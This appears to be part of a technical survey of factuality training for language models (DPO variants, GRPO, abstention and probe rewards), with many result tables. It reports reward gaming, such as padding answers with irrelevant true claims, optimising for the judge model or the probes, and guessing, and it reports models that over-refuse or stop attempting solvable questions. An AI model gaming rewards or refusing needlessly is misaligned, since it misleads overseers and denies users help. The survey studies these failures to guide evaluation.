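Most preference datasets label which answer somebody liked better. A developer can instead check the claims in both answers and label the more accurate one as preferred. The short answer about the Suez Canal would then win because its date is right, however well the other answer reads. Researchers who tried this had to deal with the problem that accurate training examples can make a model less accurate.

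### When accurate examples cause errors

Gekhman, Yona and colleagues (2024), in *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?*, found that fine-tuning a model on facts it doesn't already know makes it more likely to hallucinate. The model learned such facts slowly and hallucinated more as it learned them. Besides the facts themselves, these examples may teach the model to state things that its stored knowledge doesn't support.

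In *FLAME*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) saw a similar effect when they tried to make Llama 2 7B write more accurate biographies. They let the base model look up some of the people before writing about them, then used those biographies as training examples. The table shows averages per biography, with FActScore (the share of claims that Wikipedia supports) in percent.

| Version of Llama 2 7B | True claims | False claims | FActScore |
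|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 14.4 | 22.0 | 39.1 |
| Base model with lookup | 18.6 | 15.9 | 55.4 |
| SFT on its own biographies | 13.4 | 21.8 | 37.9 |
| SFT on the looked-up biographies | 13.5 | 23.7 | 35.7 |
| DPO, both biographies its own, ranked by FActScore | 15.4 | 20.7 | 41.6 |
| DPO, looked-up biographies preferred to its own | 12.7 | 34.9 | 23.5 |

Training the model on biographies written from looked-up information gave slightly worse results than training it on its own biographies, and using the researched biographies as the preferred answers in DPO gave far worse results. The model probably learned to imitate their specific detail and made it up when it had no sources to consult.

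Ordinary preference training can also add errors by rewarding length. When Lin and colleagues applied DPO to the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, using answer pairs chosen for instruction following, the biographies it wrote became 22% longer. True claims rose from 21.1 to 24.6 per biography, but false ones rose from 26.8 to 35.0.

### Ranking a model's own answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality*, 2023) had already avoided training on unfamiliar facts by using only answers that the model wrote itself. They sampled several answers to each prompt from Llama 1 7B, gave each answer a truth score, and used DPO to train the model to prefer the higher-scoring answer in each pair.

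They tried two scores, FActScore and one based only on the model's confidence. For the second, GPT-3.5 turned each claim into a question, and Llama 1 answered it 20 times. Llama 1's confidence in the claim was the share of its answers that fell in the largest group of matching answers.

| Version of Llama 1 7B | Biographies, true claims | Biographies, false claims | Medical answers, true claims | Medical answers, false claims |
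|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT only | 13.8 | 12.2 | 10.8 | 6.3 |
| DPO, ranked by Wikipedia | 14.8 | 3.8 | 10.9 | 4.5 |
| DPO, ranked by confidence | 10.6 | 2.9 | 12.3 | 6.9 |

Training on pairs ranked against Wikipedia removed more than two thirds of the false claims in biographies without reducing the number of true ones. Training on pairs ranked by confidence worked well for biographies but hardly changed the accuracy of medical answers.

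Human fact-checkers confirmed the gains from the Wikipedia ranking. They compared the answers with Wikipedia articles and put the accuracy of the biographies at 58% before DPO and 85% after it. For medical answers, the figures were 66% and 84%. The training also changed the model's style. GPT-4 rated the new answers less conversational in 31 of 40 cases.

### How FLAME combines accuracy and helpfulness

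Some requests to an assistant don't call for facts, so Lin and colleagues designed FLAME to treat factual requests separately. The method starts from the base version of Llama 2 70B.

1. An ordinary SFT model sorts the requests into those that need a factual answer, such as a brief history of coffee, and those that don't, such as a story about a pig that goes to the moon.
2. In SFT, the model imitates human answers to the non-factual requests. For the factual ones, it imitates answers that the base model wrote after seeing five similar requests with human answers.
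3. The resulting model writes several answers to each of a larger set of requests and grades how well they follow the instructions. These grades produce ordinary preference pairs.
4. For factual requests, a separate checker splits the answers into claims and compares them with retrieved text. The answer with the largest share of correct claims becomes the preferred one, and the answer with the smallest share becomes the rejected one. The researchers discard the pair if the two answers' grades for following instructions differ by more than half a point.
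5. DPO trains the model on both sets of pairs together.

The win rates in the table come from a GPT-4 judge, which compared each model with the one trained with ordinary SFT and DPO. The other columns show results for biographies.

| Version of Llama 2 70B | Win rate | FActScore | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model with examples in its prompt | – | 53.1 | 15.3 | 13.5 |
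| Ordinary SFT | 27.1 | 44.7 | 21.1 | 26.8 |
| then ordinary DPO | 50.0 | 42.3 | 24.6 | 35.0 |
| then DPO on factual pairs only | 40.8 | 47.1 | 19.8 | 23.9 |
| then DPO on both kinds of pair | 51.7 | 44.9 | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| FLAME's SFT | 29.1 | 49.5 | 19.9 | 19.5 |
| then DPO on both kinds of pair (full FLAME) | 51.2 | 47.9 | 25.9 | 28.5 |

Training on factual pairs alone improved accuracy, but the resulting model was less helpful than one trained with ordinary DPO. Joint training kept the helpfulness of ordinary DPO and part of the accuracy gain. Compared with ordinary alignment, the full method produced 6.5 fewer false claims per biography and 1.3 more true ones. Its FActScore was 6 to 7 points higher on two broader sets of factual requests.

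The base model still had a higher FActScore than any of the aligned versions. FLAME limited the loss of accuracy during alignment but did not prevent it. Its biographies did, however, contain ten more true claims than the base model's.

Sorting the requests mattered mainly for helpfulness. When the researchers built factual pairs from every request, including creative ones, the FActScore after DPO rose from 45.0 to 46.8, but the win rate fell from 51.7% to 46.8%.

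### More claims or fewer errors?

A factual score that rewards detail can rise even when errors increase. In *FACTALIGN*, Huang and Chen (2024) trained three small models with a method related to DPO that learns from single answers marked good or bad. They marked an answer good if its F1@100 was above 75%, and a sentence good only if Wikipedia supported every claim in it. They added general preference data to keep the models helpful.

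The table shows each model before and after training. The last column is an estimate, found by multiplying the number of claims by the share that Wikipedia didn't support.

| Model | F1@100 | Claims per answer | Precision | False claims per answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2B | 61.7 → 86.5 | 66.8 → 135.1 | 77.4% → 79.6% | 15 → 28 |
| Phi-3 Mini | 66.9 → 82.3 | 81.5 → 106.7 | 74.4% → 78.3% | 21 → 23 |
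| Llama 3 8B | 80.0 → 87.3 | 121.5 → 132.6 | 71.9% → 78.5% | 34 → 29 |

Gemma's score rose by 40.1% in relative terms, while its false claims nearly doubled. Under the F1@K formula, the extra claims at the old precision would have given a score of about 87, while the improved precision without the extra claims would have given only about 64. The test prompts asked for as much detail as possible, so adding claims was a reasonable response. Llama 3 already wrote long answers, so it had less to gain from length, and its improvement came mostly from better precision.

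F1@100 was even more misleading for general preference data. When Huang and Chen trained Gemma on these data alone, its F1@100 rose from 61.7 to 68.9 even though its precision fell from 77.4% to 69.9%.

Developers can choose the balance between precision and detail. Huang and Chen did so by labelling some training answers for precision and others for the number of true claims, then varying the mix. The reinforcement learning method in *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) applies a fixed penalty for every claim, because a model could otherwise raise its reward by adding claims, many of them wrong. In *Mask-DPO* (2025), the model learns only from the true sentences of the preferred answer and the false sentences of the rejected one, so that training does not reinforce errors in the preferred answer.

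Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, took more care than most to separate facts from style. They had a model write two nearly identical summaries of a text and kept the pair only if two automatic checkers agreed on which summary was more faithful to the text. They then trained on these pairs with DPO and scored the resulting summaries with a third checker.

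| Model, summaries of Reddit posts | Consistency after SFT | After ordinary human feedback | After factual pairs | Win rate of factual pairs against SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 84.9 | 73.1 | 94.2 | 47.2% |
| GPT-J | 89.6 | 81.5 | 93.8 | 46.8% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 91.4 | 90.2 | 93.5 | 43.4% |

Training on human preferences lowered consistency in all three models, while training on factual pairs raised it. On a set of news articles, BART's consistency rose from 61.9 to 86.6 when the two summaries in each pair were nearly identical, but only to 72.0 when they were very different, which gave the model more stylistic differences to learn from.

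An AI judge still slightly preferred the SFT summaries overall. When Ye and colleagues asked for its reasons, they found that the preferred summaries contained more detail. The models trained on factual pairs had become more faithful partly by leaving details out.

### F-DPO: reversing pairs that prefer a falsehood

Developers who already have a preference dataset can correct its labels. *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, F-DPO, that does this. The researchers used GPT-4o mini to mark every answer in the Skywork collection as factual ($h=0$) or hallucinated ($h=1$), then swapped the preferred and rejected answers when only the preferred one was hallucinated. They also added pairs in which a model had inserted errors into a correct answer. Of the final 45,000 pairs, 44% contrasted a factual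 answer with a hallucinated one.

F-DPO also changes the loss so that these pairs count for more:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\,\mathbb{E}\Big[\log\sigma\Big(\beta\big(g_\theta(y_w)-g_\theta(y_l)-\lambda\,\Delta h\big)\Big)\Big],\qquad \Delta h=h_l-h_w$$

When both answers have the same label, $\Delta h$ is 0 and the loss is the same as in ordinary DPO. When only the rejected answer is hallucinated, $\Delta h$ is 1. The main experiments set $\lambda$ to 100. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the gradient from such a pair stays near full strength until the margin approaches 100, whereas in ordinary DPO it would shrink much earlier. In *The Alignment Paradox*, by contrast, Huang and colleagues capped the margin to limit confident errors. The F-DPO paper gives no calibration results, so it is unclear whether the model became more confident in its remaining errors.

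The researchers tested F-DPO on seven models that were already assistants. The table shows the percentage of answers that GPT-4o mini scored below 5 out of 10 for factuality. The first three columns of results are for held-out prompts from the same data, and the last two are for AlpacaEval prompts.

| Model | Original | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO | Original, AlpacaEval | F-DPO, AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
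| Qwen2.5 14B | 7.2 | 8.0 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
| Qwen3 8B | 42.4 | 30.2 | 8.4 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Qwen2 7B | 18.2 | 23.8 | 8.2 | 2.0 | 1.4 |
| Llama 3 8B | 25.8 | 29.0 | 15.4 | 2.0 | 2.1 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 43.2 | 40.0 | 30.0 | 11.0 | 9.0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 7.2 | 9.2 | 6.8 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 9.8 | 14.2 | 11.6 | 4.4 | 4.5 |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse on the held-out prompts. F-DPO beat ordinary DPO on every model, although it left Gemma 2 2B worse than the original model. On AlpacaEval, where most models had little room to improve, the gains nearly disappeared and three models got slightly worse.

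GPT-4o mini both labelled the training data and produced these scores, so F-DPO may have taught the models to write answers that GPT-4o mini scores highly rather than accurate ones. Its factuality scores also reflected things other than accuracy. It gave a 9 to an answer that mostly declined to help with breaking an agency's encryption, and a 1 to an answer that went along with the request. Still, its scores correlated well with human ratings on a sample of answers (0.8). Qwen2.5 14B also improved from 50.0% to 58.5% on multiple-choice TruthfulQA, which needs no judge, though that format has the weaknesses described earlier.

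### An independent test of FLAME and FactAlign

In *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026) reported the first independent attempt to reproduce five such methods, three of which use reinforcement learning. They rebuilt FLAME at its original size of 70 billion parameters. The rebuilt model was more accurate than the original, with a FActScore on biographies of 54.2 compared with the published 47.9. But it was clearly less helpful, with a win rate against ordinary alignment of 37.7% compared with the published 51.2%. The researchers had to use substitutes for FLAME's unreleased reward models and its retired judge, which may explain some of the difference.

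FactAlign's released model beat its starting model by 2.7 points on F1@100. But when Amatya and colleagues retrained Gemma 2B without the general preference data, its score fell by 2.6 points, compared with a gain of 24.8 points when those data were included. Huang and Chen had also found no gain without those data, because the model overfitted and often repeated itself.

The researchers then applied all the methods to Llama 3.1 8B Instruct and tested them the same way. They scored the long answers with VeriScore, which checks claims against web search results. The "other requests" are factual requests from AlpacaEval.

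| Version of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Claims per biography | Precision, biographies | Precision, other requests | SimpleQA, right | SimpleQA, abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 27.6 | 35.1% | 61.8% | 3.4% | 81.2% |
| With FLAME | 23.5 | 33.8% | 62.1% | 3.2% | 85.1% |
| With FactAlign | 27.1 | 34.3% | 59.8% | 3.2% | 81.3% |

Neither method significantly improved on the original model. This test may understate what FLAME can do, because FLAME's first stage is meant to prevent errors that SFT introduces, and Meta had already trained this model with SFT. The researchers also ran each method only once, with small adapters and less computation than the original studies.

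The choice of checker affected the results more than the choice of method. When Amatya and colleagues checked the biographies against Wikipedia instead of web search, precision fell by about 20 points for the methods that wrote long answers. Two of the researchers also labelled 300 claims by hand. Where their labels agreed, VeriScore was correct on 97% of the claims it accepted but only 65% of those it rejected. Many claims that such tests count as false may therefore be true claims for which the checker found no evidence.

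Another weakness is that a true claim counts even if it is irrelevant to the question. Excluding irrelevant claims lowered precision by 4 to 7 points on biographies and 11 to 15 points on the other requests.

### Do factual pairs teach facts?

Most of the evidence suggests that these methods change which facts a model includes in its output without changing how many it has stored. The clearest example is the confidence ranking, which used no reference text but removed most of the false claims from the biographies Llama 1 generated. The model seems to have learned to omit low-confidence claims, including some true ones.

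Tian and colleagues tested the models on 59 people who did not appear in the preference training data, so any additional true claims about them must have come mostly from information the model had learned before this training. The Wikipedia ranking could in principle teach the model facts about people who were in the training data, because it indicates which of the model's guesses are right.

FactAlign's gains also extended to new topics. When Huang and Chen trained Gemma on half of their topics, factual data raised its F1@100 on the other half by 4.0 points beyond the effect of general preference data. The gain was 7.0 points on the training topics, so the model may have learned some facts or habits specific to them.

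FLAME's answers suggest a similar pattern. When asked about Marianne McAndrew, a little-known actress, the model trained with ordinary DPO wrote a detailed biography with many errors, while FLAME's biography was fairly short. Both models gave detailed and mostly correct accounts of Ji Sung, a much better-known actor.

Cohen, Biswas and de Melo (2025), in *InFact*, measured this trade-off on short questions. They used DPO to favour specific correct answers over vaguer ones, and abstentions over wrong answers. For example, "Honolulu" is a better answer to "Where was Barack Obama born?" than "the United States". The percentages below for Llama 3.1 8B are calculated from the paper's precision and recall.

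| Test | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| PopQA, before | 38.5 | 61.5 | 0 |
| PopQA, after | 35.9 | 18.9 | 45.2 |
| TriviaQA, before | 53.5 | 46.5 | 0 |
| TriviaQA, after | 47.2 | 20.1 | 32.7 |

On PopQA, the model's wrong answers fell by about 43 per 100 questions, while its right answers fell by fewer than three. On a separate test that rewards detail, its informativeness score rose from 53.4 to 64.2. The model gave more specific answers and abstained more often when it might be wrong. This is an improvement for users, but facts that a model lacks still have to come from elsewhere, such as a search tool or the continued pretraining that Yamamoto and Kawahara used before style-debiased DPO.

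## Reinforcement learning on knowledge questions

Instead of factual pairs, developers can use questions with known answers and the checkable rewards described earlier. These rewards depend only on whether the final answer is right, so polite or detailed wording does not increase them. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists factual questions alongside mathematics and code as suitable for this method. The only failure it describes is an answer that passes the check without being correct. On knowledge questions, the method can also fail when the reasoning before a correct answer contains falsehoods, because the reward reinforces both.

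Most of the studies below use a method called GRPO. The model writes a group of $N$ answers to the same question, and each answer's reward $R_i$ counts relative to the group's average:

$$A_i=R_i-\frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}R_j$$

Training makes every token of an answer more likely if $A_i$ is positive and less likely if it is negative. Suppose a model answers the question about the Suez Canal eight times and gives the right year twice. Each right answer has an $A_i$ of 0.75 and each wrong one has −0.25. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every $A_i$ is zero and the model learns nothing from the question.

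This suits mathematics, where a model can try an approach, notice a mistake and start again, a habit that also helps with other problems. But a model cannot work out by reasoning what year a canal opened. It has to recall the date, and a false start is a false claim about the world rather than an abandoned calculation.

Training on mathematics and code doesn't seem to make long answers more accurate. *Learning to Reason for Factuality* (Chen, Kulikov and colleagues, 2026) tested two reasoning models on six sets of prompts that call for detailed factual answers. For QwQ-32B, 38.3% of claims were true, compared with 51.4% for the ordinary assistant Qwen2.5 32B. DeepSeek-R1 scored 44.7%, compared with 55.0% for its ordinary counterpart, DeepSeek-V3. The models in each pair differ in more than their reinforcement learning, so this evidence is only suggestive.

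### Bringing stored facts to the surface

The most favourable results come from short questions. In *Beyond Reasoning*, Yang, Zang and colleagues (2026) trained three assistants of 7 to 8 billion parameters to answer without written reasoning. An AI judge gave a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The researchers removed every test question about a fact covered by the training questions. The table shows the three models' average accuracy in percent. Natural Questions is a set of real Google searches.

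| Test | Original | SFT | DPO | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 55.9 | 57.3 | 57.5 | 65.2 |
| Natural Questions | 24.8 | 26.2 | 25.5 | 39.1 |
| PopQA | 20.5 | 25.8 | 21.2 | 27.1 |
| SimpleQA | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.3 |

The models can't have learned the tested facts from the training questions. To find the source of the gains, the researchers sampled 128 answers to each Natural Questions item from the original models. Among questions the models had previously got wrong, they answered about half of those with 9 to 16 right samples correctly after training, but only 6% to 13% of those with none. The trained models did as well with one or two attempts as the originals had with 16 or 32, but the difference nearly disappeared when both had 256. Training had mostly made stored knowledge easier to recall. It failed on SimpleQA because the models rarely gave a right answer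 that training could reward.

The main results count only right answers, so some of the gain could come from guessing where the original models abstained. Learning to give answers in the expected form can also inflate such gains. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, trained the reasoning model GPT-OSS-20B on TriviaQA. Its score rose by 27.1 points when the answer had to match the reference exactly, but by only 9.9 points when a second model first extracted the answer from the reply. Much of the larger gain came from this change in form.

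### Precision, detail and relevance

A long answer has no single reference to match. Chen and colleagues, who work mainly at Meta, built a reward from three parts:

$$R=\frac{F}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+F)+\mu\,\mathbb{1}[\text{better than the original model's answer}]$$

$T$ is the number of checkable claims in the answer, and $F$ is the number that web search supports. VeriScore computes both. The last term is 1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to one from the model before training, and 0 otherwise. The weights $\lambda$ and $\mu$ set the importance of detail and relevance. An answer in the wrong format scores −1.

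Each part of the reward is meant to keep the model from exploiting the others. A model rewarded only for precision could state one safe fact and stop. If detail also counts, it could recite the same accurate encyclopedia article for every question. In an early run, a model asked about Leon Wildes described him as an immigration lawyer, noted that it had few details, and then listed many correct facts about immigration law. The comparison with the original answer penalizes answers like these.

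VeriScore normally takes about two minutes per answer, which is too slow for this kind of training. The researchers cut the time to less than five seconds by running its steps in parallel. They trained Llama 3.1 8B Instruct with SFT and then with either DPO or GRPO. The table shows averages over the six sets of prompts, with win rates measured against the original model.

| Training after SFT | $\lambda$ | $\mu$ | Precision | Supported claims | Unsupported claims | Win rate |
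|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model, before SFT) | – | – | 45.0% | 23.5 | 22.1 | 50.0% |
| DPO | – | – | 67.8% | 25.7 | – | 37.8% |
| GRPO, precision only | 0 | 0 | 69.7% | 30.0 | 10.1 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, precision and detail | 0.01 | 0 | 74.5% | 38.3 | 10.5 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, precision and relevance | 0 | 0.1 | 68.1% | 29.0 | 10.8 | 54.4% |
| GRPO, all three | 0.01 | 0.1 | 67.1% | 32.8 | 12.8 | 51.8% |
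| GRPO, all three, more weight on detail | 0.1 | 0.1 | 67.0% | 44.2 | 17.0 | 45.7% |

Rewarding precision alone did not make the answers less detailed, possibly because the precision term already favours some detail. Its denominator is $T$ plus 1, to avoid dividing by zero, so a single true claim scores only 0.5, while nine true claims score 0.9. Helpfulness did suffer, and the judge preferred the new answers only 43.5% of the time. Adding the reward for detail improved both factual measures but lowered the win rate further, because the model padded its answers with true but less relevant statements.

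Chen and colleagues' main model sets $\lambda$ to 0, so its reward includes only precision and relevance. Its precision was almost the same as the DPO model's, but its win rate was 16.6 points higher. Not all of that advantage comes from reinforcement learning, because the researchers chose the DPO pairs for precision and similar length, not relevance. Comparing DPO with GRPO trained on precision alone is fairer, and there GRPO was ahead by 1.9 points on precision and 5.7 on win rate.

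VeriScore supplied both the reward and the final scores, though with different underlying models. No human checked the answers. Because VeriScore often rejects true claims for lack of evidence, the model may have partly learned to prefer facts that are easy to find online.

*Learning from Unreliable Operator References* (2026) describes a similar conflict in customer support. Rewarding precision alone led to fewer unsupported claims than rewarding both precision and coverage, but the agent answered fewer requests and met customers' needs less often. Rewarding coverage alone did not discourage the agent from adding invented information.

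### Paying a model to refuse

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, gave the model a small reward for admitting ignorance. On short questions, a right answer earned 1 point, a refusal 0.1 and a wrong answer 0. Answering therefore has a higher expected reward than refusing only if the model is more than 10% likely to be right.

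The small model Qwen3 4B responded much as this arithmetic predicts. On TriviaQA, its right answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%, and its wrong answers fell from 65.9% to 28.9%. On SimpleQA, where fewer than 4% of its attempts had been right, it stopped answering most questions. Its wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and its right answers from 2.7% to 1.8%. However, *Honesty Is a Race* (Bottman and Oblomkov, 2026) found that a model can stop attempting even problems it often solves if the reward for "I don't know" is higher than the average reward for an attempt.

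The other model that Wang and colleagues trained became cautious before it became more accurate. Its wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 steps, and its accuracy began to climb only after that. The caution also depended on the prompt. In a separate test, the researchers included an instruction to say "I don't know" in half of the training prompts. When they left it out of the test prompts, the model no longer recognized any of the unanswerable questions.

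For long answers, the main reward was 1 if every claim was true and 0 otherwise, with small penalties for bad formatting and thin content. The table shows Qwen3 4B before and after training. The last two columns are the average number of claims multiplied by the share that were true or false.

| Test | Answers with no false claims | Claims per answer | True claims | False claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
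| FACTS Grounding | 47.1% → 79.4% | 8.5 → 4.2 | 7.1 → 3.9 | 1.4 → 0.3 |
| FActScore biographies | 5.0% → 44.2% | 16.6 → 8.0 | 4.8 → 6.1 | 11.8 → 1.9 |
| LongFact | 38.0% → 73.0% | 22.6 → 14.7 | 20.3 → 14.3 | 2.3 → 0.4 |

After training, the model made ten fewer false claims per answer on the biographies and one more true claim. On LongFact, it made two fewer false claims but also six fewer true ones. The rise in flawless biographies overstates the improvement, because the trained model refused about 30% of these requests and the scoring counts a refusal as an answer with no false claims. Perhaps only 14% of requests led to a biography without errors.

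The answers became shorter despite the penalty for thin content. When the researchers instead rewarded the model for making as many claims as it had before training, its answers became longer but less accurate.

### Using the model's own doubts as a reward

Checking claims on the web is expensive. Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026), in *Features as Rewards*, replaced most of this checking with probes, small classifiers that read a model's internal state. The researchers, at the interpretability company Goodfire, first had Gemini 2.5 Pro search the web and label claims made by Gemma 3 12B, then trained probes to predict the labels. The method works as follows:

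1. One probe finds the claims in Gemma's answer, and another estimates whether each is false.
2. When a claim looks false, the system asks Gemma whether to keep, retract or correct it.
3. Further probes score the retraction or correction. Gemma's original version also judges whether it is readable and on topic, and the product of the scores is the reward.

The probes read a frozen copy of the original model during training, which makes it harder for the trained model to get around them by changing its internal state. The researchers estimate that the rewards for the first 300 training steps cost about $3,800, compared with about $344,000 for Gemini with web search.

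The complete system made 58% fewer false claims than the original model. The trained model alone, without the probes, accounted for only 10 percentage points of this reduction. Another 35 came from inserting retractions and corrections while the model was still writing, which made the rest of the answer more careful. The other 13 came from fixing or withdrawing the flagged claims themselves.

Prasad and colleagues checked whether the trained model had become less informative. Without the inserted corrections, its answers averaged 63.4 claims, compared with 63.6 for the original model. Gemini preferred the trained model's answers in 50.9% of 1,000 comparisons, so their general quality had hardly changed. These checks suggest that the 10% reduction did not come from saying less. With corrections inserted, the average fell to 59.1 claims, so a small part of the 58% reduction may have come from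 saying less.

Gemini both labelled the probes' training data and measured the results, although the researchers checked samples by hand. The probes caught only 56% of the trained model's false claims, and the model failed to fix or properly retract 42% of the claims they caught.

### Falsehoods on the way to a right answer

Letting a model reason in writing often helps it recall a fact. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, found two reasons for this in Gemini 2.5 Flash. Extra text gives the model more computation, even if the text is just "Let me think" repeated many times. Recalling related facts also helps, as when the model lists the first nine kings of Nepal and then recalls the tenth.

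But the related facts can be wrong. On SimpleQA Verified, 41.4% of the reasoning texts with only true facts led to a right answer, compared with 26.4% of those with at least one false fact. Hard questions produce more false facts and more wrong answers, but a smaller gap remained when the researchers compared texts written for the same question.

A reward based only on the final answer does not penalize false facts in the reasoning before it. For example, a model might consider 1859 as the year the Suez Canal opened, reject it and answer 1869. The answer earns the full reward, and GRPO makes all of the text more likely, including the part about 1859.

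Atmakuru and Goyal (2026), in *LLMs Memorize Their Own Hallucinations During Post-Training*, tested whether models remember their own false statements from training. They trained six Qwen3 and Olmo models, with up to 30 billion parameters, on questions from TriviaQA and from QuALITY, a set of questions about articles and stories. They saved eight checkpoints during training. In a sample of reasoning texts that led to right answers, 27% to 55% of the sentences contained a falsehood.

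GPT-4.1 mini found false statements in these texts and turned each into a multiple-choice question, with the falsehood as one option and three plausible alternatives. The memorization score of a falsehood $h$ is

$$m(h)=\frac{1}{n-k}\sum_{j=k+1}^{n}a_j(h)\;-\;a_k(h)$$

Here $a_j(h)$ is 1 if checkpoint $j$ picks the falsehood and 0 if it doesn't, $k$ is the last checkpoint before the model wrote the falsehood, and $n$ is the final checkpoint. If a model didn't pick the falsehood at checkpoint $k$ but picked it at three of the five later checkpoints, the score is 0.6. For comparison, the researchers collected falsehoods in the same way from questions that the models never trained on, so these falsehoods earned no reward.

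The table shows average scores in percentage points, beside each model's accuracy on new questions before and after the same period of training.

| Model | QuALITY, rewarded | QuALITY, unrewarded | QuALITY accuracy | TriviaQA, rewarded | TriviaQA, unrewarded | TriviaQA accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 5.85 | 0.89 | 42.7 → 53.7 | 3.19 | −0.70 | 52.9 → 53.7 |
| Qwen3 8B | 6.14 | 0.24 | 47.5 → 54.2 | 3.71 | −0.76 | 65.7 → 65.6 |
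| Qwen3 14B | 5.52 | 0.58 | 51.7 → 59.2 | 3.56 | 0.09 | 71.7 → 72.3 |
| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 4.44 | 0.56 | 49.0 → 56.9 | 3.77 | −0.23 | 73.1 → 75.5 |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 5.11 | −0.02 | 45.9 → 50.6 | 4.24 | 0.66 | 53.6 → 57.3 |
| OLMoE 1B-7B | 6.88 | 0.55 | 38.1 → 42.2 | 5.58 | 0.14 | 53.7 → 56.3 |

Recall of rewarded falsehoods rose by 4.83 points on average, compared with 0.17 points for unrewarded ones. Accuracy on new questions also rose in 11 of the 12 cases, so a developer who checked only the final answers would have concluded that the training worked.

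On TriviaQA, the models memorized falsehoods they had retracted almost exactly as strongly as those they hadn't, with an average difference of 0.08 points. A further pass through the data didn't erase what they had memorized. Adding a penalty for moving away from the starting model lowered the average score by only 0.52 points, though the penalty was very light.

The effect was strongest on hard questions. GRPO explains this well, because a lone right answer among eight gets an $A_i$ of 0.875, while each of seven right answers gets 0.125. Yang and colleagues found that hard questions were also the most useful for improving recall. Training only on questions that the original model had failed in all 128 attempts produced 83% of the full gain. However, their models wrote no reasoning, so a right answer had no false statements attached to it. Training this way might avoid the problem, but neither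 study tested this.

The models also became less likely to reject false answers. When the researchers replaced one of the options with "None of the above", the models chose it 7.23 percentage points less often after training with the reward than before. Atmakuru and Goyal call this a fall in abstention, although rejecting the other three options is not quite the same as admitting ignorance.

The study's main limitation is that it relies on multiple-choice questions, and a model that picks a falsehood from a list may never state it unprompted. The researchers also measured the probability of each falsehood given only the original question. This probability jumped after the rewarded training step and stayed high, but it did not jump for unrewarded falsehoods. This makes it more likely that the model memorized the rewarded falsehoods, but doesn't show how often users would see these errors.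 The unrewarded falsehoods also came from questions the model was not trained on, so some of the difference may come from practising a question rather than from the reward. Unrewarded wrong answers to the training questions would have been a better control.

Several methods now reward the reasoning as well. In *Reasoning Models Hallucinate More* (2025), a verifier checks each sentence against supplied evidence. *Reasoning Error from Known Fact* (2026) looks for steps that conflict with the model's usual output, so it needs no outside source. When Wang and colleagues checked every claim in the reasoning, scores improved on FACTS Grounding but fell on LongFact, perhaps because the judge penalized guesses that the model later corrected. Atmakuru and Goyal's results suggest that such guesses do some harm, but penalizing all of them could discourage the exploration that makes reasoning useful.

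### What each reward would have to check

Each of these rewards can rise without a matching gain in accuracy, and each calls for a different check.

| Reward | How the score can mislead | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| Right final answer, no reasoning | The model guesses instead of abstaining | Wrong answers and abstentions, counted separately |
| Right final answer after reasoning | The model memorizes falsehoods from its reasoning | Whether it later repeats them, including those it retracted |
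| Precision, detail and relevance | The model pads its answers or picks facts that are easy to verify | A sample of claims, checked by people for truth and relevance |
| No false claims, with credit for refusing | The model refuses or says less | True claims per answer, and behaviour without the instruction to refuse |
| Probes of the model's internal state | The model satisfies the probes without being right | Claims checked by a source that played no part in training the probes |

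Checking the reasoning can be inexpensive if developers do it after training instead of verifying every sentence during training. Atmakuru and Goyal spent about $35 on each set of TriviaQA falsehoods and about $10 on each QuALITY set.
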